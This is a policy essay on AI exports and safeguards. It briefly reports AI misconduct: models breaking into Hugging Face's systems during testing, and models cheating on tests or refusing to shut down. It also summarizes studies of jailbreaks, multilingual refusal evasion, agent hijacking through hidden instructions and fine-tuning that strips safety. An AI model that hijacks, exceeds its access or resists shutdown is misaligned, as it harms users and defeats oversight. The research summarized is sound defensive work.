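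All of these duties fell on the developer. Foreign customers had broken no condition, and no promise from them would have restored their access sooner. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

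European reactions suggest how buyers may protect themselves against losing access to a model. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin says Europe must run its own models because someone can switch off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Fable 5, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to data center investments. Such contracts would leave the developer's filters in place. A buyer that ran its own model, starting from an open one, would have to build its own filters, and the model's trained refusals would matter much more.

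### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI compared those refusals in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results are relevant to foreign buyers who would do the same.

CAISI sent the models plainly harmful requests, using a common technique for getting around refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

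Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent reads a document or web page containing hidden instructions and follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This matters to ordinary buyers because the victim is the agent's own user. But a buyer cannot judge from the ratio alone how often hijacking would succeed, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12 percent compared with 1 percent, or 96 percent compared with 8 percent.

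CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also chose the benchmarks and the rival models, which is a reason to look for tests by others, though the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large for small design choices to explain.

Researchers at the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found something similar in January 2025. They gave the original R1 model 50 harmful requests, again with a technique for evading refusals, and it blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26 percent. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, failed to block 96 percent, which suggests that a developer's effort on safety matters more than its nationality. Cisco sells security products for AI and so has a reason to publicize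 weaknesses, but these results do not favor American models in general.

DeepSeek published its own safety assessment in *Nature* in September 2025, shortly before CAISI published. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the model performed much better with the company's "risk control system", which screens conversations for harmful content. Someone who downloads the weights, as CAISI did, gets the built-in safety but not this filter, so a clinic in Nairobi that runs R1 on its own machine would have to add one.

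These results all concern models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released several generations, so the results are weak evidence about how a model such as Kimi K3 behaves.

### Refusals in other languages

If a developer tests its safeguards mainly in English, the same product may be less safe in Malaysia or Kenya. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model gave harmful help for fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English, compared with 53 percent in Zulu. For 79 percent of the requests, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of the study's four least-used languages. It did so much less often in widely used languages.

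This weakness reached foreign users even though GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's own service, the delivery method that keeps the most safeguards. Users in the United States could also exploit it with a translation program. However, OpenAI could fix it centrally, and the model is now several generations old.

In 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, but by much less than in the GPT-4 study. The two studies used different requests and models, so the smaller gap does not prove that the problem has shrunk. A buyer in Kenya would learn more from a test of its chosen model in Swahili, which an export contract could require at little cost.

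### How retraining weakens safeguards

Many buyers retrain a model to suit their own needs, a process called fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful material, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from under 2 percent to almost 90 percent.

The results for retraining with no harmful intent are more worrying for honest buyers. After training on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about one in 20 to nearly one in three, and an open Llama 2 model's rate rose from almost zero to 16 percent. A national AI project that adapts a foreign model to its country's language and laws could easily weaken the model's safeguards by accident in the same way. Many such projects build on open-weight models.

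On a hosted service, the developer can screen the training data, test the result and keep its filters running over the retrained model. With open weights, the buyer has to do this itself. A careful health ministry could restore most of the lost refusals with further safety training, but nobody can make a less careful user do so.

### How far behind the open models are

Weak safeguards on open models would matter less if those models were years behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading Chinese open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Because the institute is British, it has less of a stake in the export competition than CAISI, though Britain is a close American ally.

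If the same lag holds for Fable 5, an open model with similar cyber skill would be on the internet between October 2026 and January 2027. The lag may change, and Beijing's draft export controls could keep the strongest Chinese models from being published, but this extrapolation gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic's filters can keep a new ability away from attackers. Defenders can make full use of those months only if they have access to the new model, and in June 2026 foreign defenders lost more than two weeks of that time.

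## Whether competition for market share loosens safeguards

Developers decide how often their models refuse requests and how much their filters block, and strict settings can drive customers away. According to the third premise of the spread argument, rivalry will make developers loosen these safeguards. This counts against exports only if the pressure comes from foreign competition. If OpenAI cut its testing short to stay ahead of Anthropic, it might have done so without either company selling anything abroad.

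### Races to the bottom and to the top

In a race to the bottom, one competitor lowers its standards to win business, the others follow, and all end up with lower standards than they wanted. The usual worry is that governments will relax pollution or labor laws to attract factories.

A large market with strict rules can also raise standards elsewhere, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in his book *Trading Up* (1995). California has led on car emission standards since the early 1970s, and a carmaker may find it cheaper to build one clean car for everyone than a separate version for California. Vogel and Kagan say in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that trade has this effect only under certain circumstances.

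The evidence is mixed on whether strict standards in one market spread to the places that trade with it. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found signs that they do in developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission standards. Brian Greenhill and his co-authors found that a country's labor rights depend less on how much it trades than on the labor rights of its trading partners. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, compared the costs of pollution control across American states and found that California had at best a minor influence. One possible reason for the difference is that governments can easily keep out cars that pollute, but can't easily keep out clean cars made in polluting factories.

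Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the European Union's AI law, then still a draft. They expected companies to sell some EU-compliant products worldwide because the EU market is large, its rules are strict, and keeping two versions of a product can be expensive. They expected a weaker effect on many government systems because the markets for those systems are more regional. This matters because governments are important buyers in the export contest.

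Some safeguards are harder to vary by country than others. A developer that wanted looser trained refusals for Brazil would have to train and test a second model, but it can easily use different filter settings for each country. European law is therefore more likely to raise worldwide standards for training and testing than for filters.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how rivalry can reduce safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

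score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The extra danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens once in *n* races with *n* teams, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

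*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, but a shortcut still helps it just as much. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable. A larger μ makes skill more important, so a shortcut is less likely to change the result. If μ is 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
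|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any capabilities. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. In the last case, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

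*s* = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

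### When the prize is foreign customers

The model fits a race for a single invention better than a contest for customers. A developer that comes second in Brazil still sells there, and it can win back a lost customer the next year. Losing a sale is also far less serious than a disaster, so enmity should be low. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but some buyers will pay for them. A bank wants an AI agent that resists hijacking because the bank would be the victim. In these ways, a market should be safer than the race in the model.

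In other ways, competition for market share could be more dangerous than the contest in the model. A disaster in the model is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, whereas the victims of misuse are mostly strangers to the company that sold the AI, so the company has less reason to pay for a filter that would prevent an attack on a hospital. The model also counts only the winner's safety, but in a market many AI systems are available at once, and an attacker can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. A new seller can therefore add danger even if no existing seller changes anything.

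### How market share could affect safeguards

AI developers can face foreign competition in their home market as well as abroad. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models have won business users in the United States because they are often cheaper, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. An American developer that loosened its filters in response might be defending its home market rather than seeking customers abroad.

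Refusals are the most direct way for a safeguard to reduce sales, since a buyer may try another model if one refuses a harmless request. Yet when Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's filter in the summer of 2026, it accepted more mistaken refusals even though customers could switch to Chinese models. A developer can also loosen restrictions only for users it has vetted, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.6-cyber less restricted for trusted security researchers. There appears to be no public case of a developer weakening refusals because foreign buyers preferred a Chinese model.

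There is better evidence of Chinese pressure on prices. On the same day in September 2026, Anthropic released a model that cost about 40 percent less to use than its predecessor, and OpenAI released two models at half the price of the previous series. UDN's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客* attributes the growing price competition to cheap Chinese models, though the two companies were also competing with each other. When prices fall, a filter that costs the same to run takes a larger share of revenue. If a filter costs 2 cents per request, it takes 5 percent of the revenue at a price of 40 cents and 10 percent at 20 cents. Anthropic nevertheless says it tested its cheaper model extensively and gave it safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

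Competition could also lead companies to test new models less before releasing them. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, gives a technical reason for faster tests. New training methods let the company improve models more often, so it planned to rely on automated tests with occasional deeper ones.

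Any pressure to hurry probably comes more from other American companies than from Chinese ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gap between American developers is usually a few months at most, while their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the model, if everyone knows these gaps, the nearest rival, here another American company, limits how careful the leader can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American lead in computing power at one to two years and argues that safety work costs too little to decide the race.

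Some customers want more control over a model, such as fewer limits on its use or a copy on their own servers. Foreign buyers who fear that the US could cut off their access have good reason to ask for their own copy. But the best-known demand to drop usage limits came from the US government, in its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because the demand was domestic and Anthropic refused it, the dispute is not an example of a company giving in to foreign pressure.

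### Open weights as a way to win users

A developer can win users quickly by publishing a model's weights for free, and American politicians cite competition with China as a reason to support open-weight releases. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want the government to give American open-weight developers more access to computing power and call the expansion of these models a national security imperative.

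Head Topics reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

Competition with China is only one reason to support open models. The White House says they give startups cheaper and more dependable options. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who urged the government to avoid premature restrictions, also stands to sell more chips if many companies run their own models. Amodei objected that more capable open models could help people develop biological weapons, but his company earns its money from closed ones. The timing of American releases doesn't establish whether competition with China prompted them. OpenAI published gpt-oss seven months after DeepSeek's R1, which is consistent with a response to China, but Meta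 had been publishing its Llama models since 2023, before DeepSeek was well known abroad.

American open models could improve safety if they replaced Chinese models that refuse fewer harmful requests. Whether they would depends on the developer, since Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as DeepSeek's R1 in Cisco's test.

### Two companies rewrite their safety policies

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

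Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40 percent. OpenAI could argue that attackers will simply use the rival's model, and lower its own standard to anything above 40 percent. If other developers reasoned the same way, the least careful one would determine how far the rest could lower their safeguards. The clause is meant to prevent this by requiring that the overall risk stay about the same, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has.

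Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause about rivals in OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but it covers American and foreign rivals equally. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of it. The same update moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework, which according to Fortune made a mandatory test voluntary. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists new criteria for the risks it tracks and gives no competitive reason for removing persuasion.

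Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its protections fell short. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

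This is probably the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of competition, but none of these statements names a Chinese company or mentions foreign sales. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation. An American law could solve that problem among American companies, regardless of what happens to exports.

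### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, both companies held work back despite the competition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describe OpenAI's measures in August. OpenAI's own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and *People must remain in control of the future* describe later ones.

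| 2026 | What the company held back | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that missed new security requirements, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Astra's possible cyber abilities and a wider tightening of standards |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
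| By November | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The pause and the new requirements came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July.

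Anthropic's six-week delay is short but not trivial. It equals about 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

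Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, though they were also joining a major stock index.

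The pauses are also weaker evidence about market share than about the race to build better models, because both companies kept selling and foreign customers could still buy everything they had bought before. OpenAI released its half-price models in the same month that it paused training, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company gave up a product it could have sold. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is also better evidence. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

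Foreign rivalry still affects how long such pauses can last. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. These objections concern who leads in AI, and a company could share them even if it had no foreign customers.

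### Competing to look safer

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in them. He sees a similar effect with some customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the strategy also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

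Developers have copied each other's safety measures. After Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed similar frameworks, and California and New York later wrote the idea into law. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counts this among the policy's successes but criticizes the company for later dropping its firm commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic again by promising outside evaluators more access, this time during training.

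Some Chinese developers have made safety commitments too. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and DeepSeek later published its own assessment of R1. A company trying to catch up would have little reason to do either if competition always lowered standards. But signing a commitment takes less work than running filters, and a good reputation may help a Chinese company sell abroad.

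### Data that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause | When safeguards should loosen | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for foreign customers | When Chinese models gain users in a country, and mostly in that country | Filter settings and refusal rates by country, reasons for lost sales |
| Chinese models in general | Everywhere, soon after a strong Chinese release | Dated logs of changes to safeguards |
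| Domestic rivalry | Everywhere, soon after an American rival's release | The same logs, and time spent on testing |
| Cost | When prices fall or computing power is scarce, whoever the rival is | Cost of filters per request |

Outside researchers could collect some of this data themselves by sending the same harmful requests to a model from several countries every month. Suppose an American model refuses 90 percent in both Brazil and Japan. Chinese models then gain many users in Brazil but few in Japan, and the refusal rate falls to 80 percent in Brazil and 88 percent in Japan. The extra fall in Brazil is 8 percentage points:

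(90 − 80) − (90 − 88) = 8

That would suggest foreign competition mattered, as long as no other change was unique to Brazil. The method would detect changes to filters but not to trained refusals, which are the same in every country. It should also include harmless requests, to show whether the developer was trying to reduce mistaken refusals.

Beijing's draft export controls could provide a useful test of whether competition loosens safeguards, because they may change how much competition American companies face for reasons unrelated to American safety policy. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Chinese state media in October, Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas. If Beijing keeps other strong models at home, researchers could check whether American developers tighten their filters in the countries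 that lose access to those models.

Outside evaluators with enough access could also investigate a company's reasons for loosening safeguards. UDN reports that OpenAI has discussed such work with the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. If evaluators could read the internal record of each decision to loosen a filter, they could see whether the staff who proposed it were worried about Anthropic, a Chinese rival or electricity costs.

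## American and Chinese offers of safety standards and training

Importers may copy a supplier's safety practices because they find them useful, without any threat or reward. This is called norm diffusion. Unlike compliance with a security condition, it does not depend on continued pressure from the supplier. A data center in São Paulo that records every visitor only because its American licence requires it may stop once the licence expires, whereas an operator that has adopted the norm would keep the records even after switching to Chinese chips.

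Diffusion, in which importers copy safety practices, avoids most of the problems with leverage because the exporter does not have to withhold anything, inspect anyone or carry out a threat. But importers will mostly copy the practices that protect themselves. A Brazilian bank has good reason to copy a test for agent hijacking, but much less reason to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Diffusion should therefore work better for ordinary security than for preventing severe misuse, unless somebody deliberately teaches importers how to prevent it.

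### Three ways a practice can spread

If an American cloud service logs every administrator's actions by default, a Kenyan ministry will probably leave logging on, because turning it off takes effort. The default therefore affects even officials who never think about safety, but such officials may not notice if the ministry's next supplier leaves logging off.

A government can also copy a standard into its procurement rules. If a tender requires a test for weapons knowledge, every bidder's model has to pass it, whether the bidder is American or Chinese. But a ministry without its own testers may have to accept a signed statement from the bidder that its model passed.

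Training officials and engineers is slower. An engineer who has learned to test one model for dangerous chemistry can repeat the test on any other. But she may leave for a better-paid job, and a course run by a supplier may mostly teach her to use that supplier's products.

### What arrives with the stack

Supporters of American exports often claim that buying the American AI stack means adopting its standards. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026), Matthew Rose of the software company Snowflake argues that a country building hospitals or power grids on American AI adopts American standards for "privacy, security, and accountability by default", and that the choice is nearly impossible to reverse. Snowflake leads one of the consortia in the US export program, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

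Rose is partly right about hosted services, which come with the developer's filters and account monitoring. But each developer sets these itself, so two ministries that buy from different American developers could get quite different safeguards.

An importer that runs its own equipment can remove the filters, the logs and even the model's refusals. On a hosted service, a ministry can still give an AI agent access to far more records than its task requires.

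Foreign users who downloaded DeepSeek's models got the models' political slant but not much protection against misuse. The downloadable models come without the company's filter, and they complied with most harmful requests in CAISI's 2025 tests. They also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

High switching costs can keep default settings in place for years, whether the defaults are good or bad. A ministry that never changes its settings may not have adopted the norm behind them. Better evidence of adoption would be a ministry that switched from an American model to Kimi K3 and asked the new supplier for equivalent filters.

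### China's plan and its new organization

China's government emphasizes access to AI in its offer to other countries. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes cooperation in 13 areas, including data centers, open-source software, energy use and public services. The point on safety covers risk assessment, testing, emergency response and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It does not mention biological weapons, and it addresses loss of control only through general calls for AI to be safe and controllable.

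The plan also proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, Kenya could accept a test done in Shanghai without repeating it. That would help a government with few experts, but an AI system that passed a weak test in one country could then be sold in every other participating country. The same sentence proposes training programs, joint laboratories and events that match AI suppliers with buyers.

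Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Any state may join. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from a European standards project in China, a Council will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities:

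- building AI skills and access in developing countries;
- matching supply with demand, including through joint open-source projects;
- supporting the United Nations' work on AI.

The founding agreement also commits members to safe and trustworthy AI, but a shared safety test is not among the priorities.

WAICO is still at an early stage, and in August 2026 it had not yet settled its leadership. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify its founding agreement, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

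### Training and the United Nations

At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also asked governments to keep AI under human control. If the places were split evenly among WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get about 135. That could be enough to staff a small testing office in each country, but the places could be for courses on installing Huawei servers as well as courses on testing for weapons knowledge.

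China has pursued the same aim at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building in July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors. China and Zambia then set up a group of supporting countries. In September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include Russia, India and several Central Asian states, welcomed both the resolution and the group (GMT8 Press, 2025). These efforts mostly concern who can use AI and only partly how to test it.

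### The Chinese safety framework

China's most detailed public guidance on severe risks is in a document written mainly for Chinese readers. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe its treatment of nearly 30 risks, including these:

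- *Weapons.* Terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data.
- *Loss of control.* Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages and have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.
- *Open models.* Defects in a published model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain it for harmful purposes.

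For open models, the only remedy is to assess more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This is a serious gap for importers, because many of them download Chinese AI models.

The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer think it is aimed mostly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, though it has an official English translation. The regulator launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event. At the United Nations the following week, China instead presented an initiative encouraging other countries to adopt AI across their economies. A Kenyan official who follows Chinese diplomacy will therefore hear much more about using AI than about preventing people from using it to build weapons.

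The framework could still influence importers by changing the products they buy. Four months after the first version appeared in 2024, the standards committee published a draft list of technical standards to implement it, and some standards on labeling AI-generated content are now in force. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for developing, deploying and using AI, such as a way to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. If Chinese developers built these measures into their models, foreign users would get some of them by default. China's binding AI rules have so far focused mainly on political content, so defaults restricting such content may reach foreign users first.

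In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its framework with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The preface discusses AI agents, models that improve themselves, and whether the technology could develop beyond human prediction and control. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the framework also analyzes real cases in which models cheated on tests or refused to shut down. For agents, it recommends a unique identity, no more access than the task needs, and human approval for high-risk actions. An importer could write all three requirements into a contract with any supplier.

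### CAISI's guidance and partners

American guidance covers severe misuse in more detail. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that any organization can use for general concerns such as privacy, bias and security. In more specific draft guidance, revised in January 2025, NIST recommends that developers estimate how a model might help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, protect its weights from theft, and test its safeguards before release. The draft concerns deliberate misuse, so it is less useful for dealing with a model that acts harmfully by itself. CAISI's work on agent hijacking covers part of that problem.

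In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test their new models before and after release. These agreements give foreign governments no access to the models, but those governments can benefit from the methods CAISI develops. In autumn 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that provide for cooperation between CAISI and those countries' AI safety institutes. These allies are rich and have far more experts than most countries in WAICO.

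The US export program does little to fill this gap because it does not require applicants to teach buyers how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### A toolkit for partner governments

IFP proposed a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit" that would let a partner government test models itself. Commerce left the idea out of its call for proposals, so for now it is only a design. The toolkit would combine testing software with hardware to run and retrain models. It could work like this in Indonesia:

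1. The government chooses standard tests, such as attempts to get help with a chemical weapon or to evade refusals, and adds its own tests for local law.
2. The developer loads a closed model onto the toolkit's hardware, which uses confidential computing to keep the weights secret.
3. Indonesian officials run the tests and see the answers.
4. The hardware helps to confirm that the version they tested is the one the developer will supply.

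This would give Indonesia evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Officials could also repeat the tests on every new version, including normal updates.

The number of tests matters a great deal. Suppose officials send a model 100 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses all of them. A common statistical rule gives the highest failure rate that would still be reasonably consistent with this result:

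highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests = 3 ÷ 100 = 3 percent

To rule out a failure rate above 0.1 percent, the officials need to test about 3,000 requests and see no failures. Even then, the result applies only to requests like the ones they tried, and a skilled attacker will try others.

Some tests also require knowledge that few governments have. An official can see whether a model refused, but only a specialist can judge whether its answer would help someone make a virus more dangerous. CAISI could supply trained people along with the software, though it would have good reason to withhold the most sensitive questions.

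IFP's example tests cover weapons, robustness and getting around a model's refusals, but not loss of control. A buyer of AI agents would also want to know whether a model exceeds its instructions, hides mistakes or resists being switched off. The proposed hardware could also run tests for these behaviors.

| Offer | Severe misuse | Loss of control | Content, privacy or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Action Plan | General measures against misuse | General calls for controllable AI | Access to computing power, data and skills |
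| WAICO | No specific program among its priorities | No specific program among its priorities | Training, access and business matching |
| Chinese framework 2.0 | Weapons knowledge | Human decisions, circuit breakers | Political content, privacy, jobs |
| NIST and CAISI | Weapons and cyberattacks | Agent hijacking | Privacy and bias |
| US export program | No required test | No required test | Cybersecurity |
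| IFP's proposed toolkit | Weapons, evading refusals | Not in its examples | Compliance with local law |

### Signatures and actual use

WAICO's 38 members show that many governments are interested in China's offer. A Chinese research center estimates that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. They include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries for which BIS added chip licences in November 2026. But governments can sign the agreement without changing how their ministries test models, and they may sign to get cheaper technology or good relations with Beijing.

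Some evidence suggests that American methods have influenced foreign rules. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published a comparison of Singapore's AI testing framework with NIST's framework, and Japan made a similar comparison for its business guidelines in 2024. A company that follows one framework can therefore reuse much of the work for the other. But Singapore and Japan wrote their own texts, so this is closer to making standards compatible than to copying them.

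A country can import AI products from both the United States and China without copying either supplier's approach. South Koreans use American frontier models and Chinese open-weight ones, but their country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, concentrates on ten sensitive areas of use, including health care, energy and hiring. OhmyNews contrasts this with the American focus on how powerful a model is and China's focus on what AI systems do.

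No law outside the United States and China is widely known to copy safety language from NIST or the Chinese framework. A tender in Jakarta or Nairobi that required American and Chinese bidders to run the same test of whether their models can help build weapons would be better evidence of diffusion than copied language, as would an office that kept running such tests after its foreign trainers left.

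### Why importers take from both

Many governments see no reason to choose between the United States and China. Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024, and has also joined WAICO. Malaysia joined WAICO in July 2026 and four months later accepted an American offer of money for its government AI project. According to IFP, Indonesia relies on the United States for security and on China for investment in infrastructure. An importer that takes from both gets more training and is less exposed if one supplier cuts it off.

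Importers also want a say in the rules. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in AI. In 2024, the General Assembly had adopted both an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, in March, and a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, in July, each without a vote.

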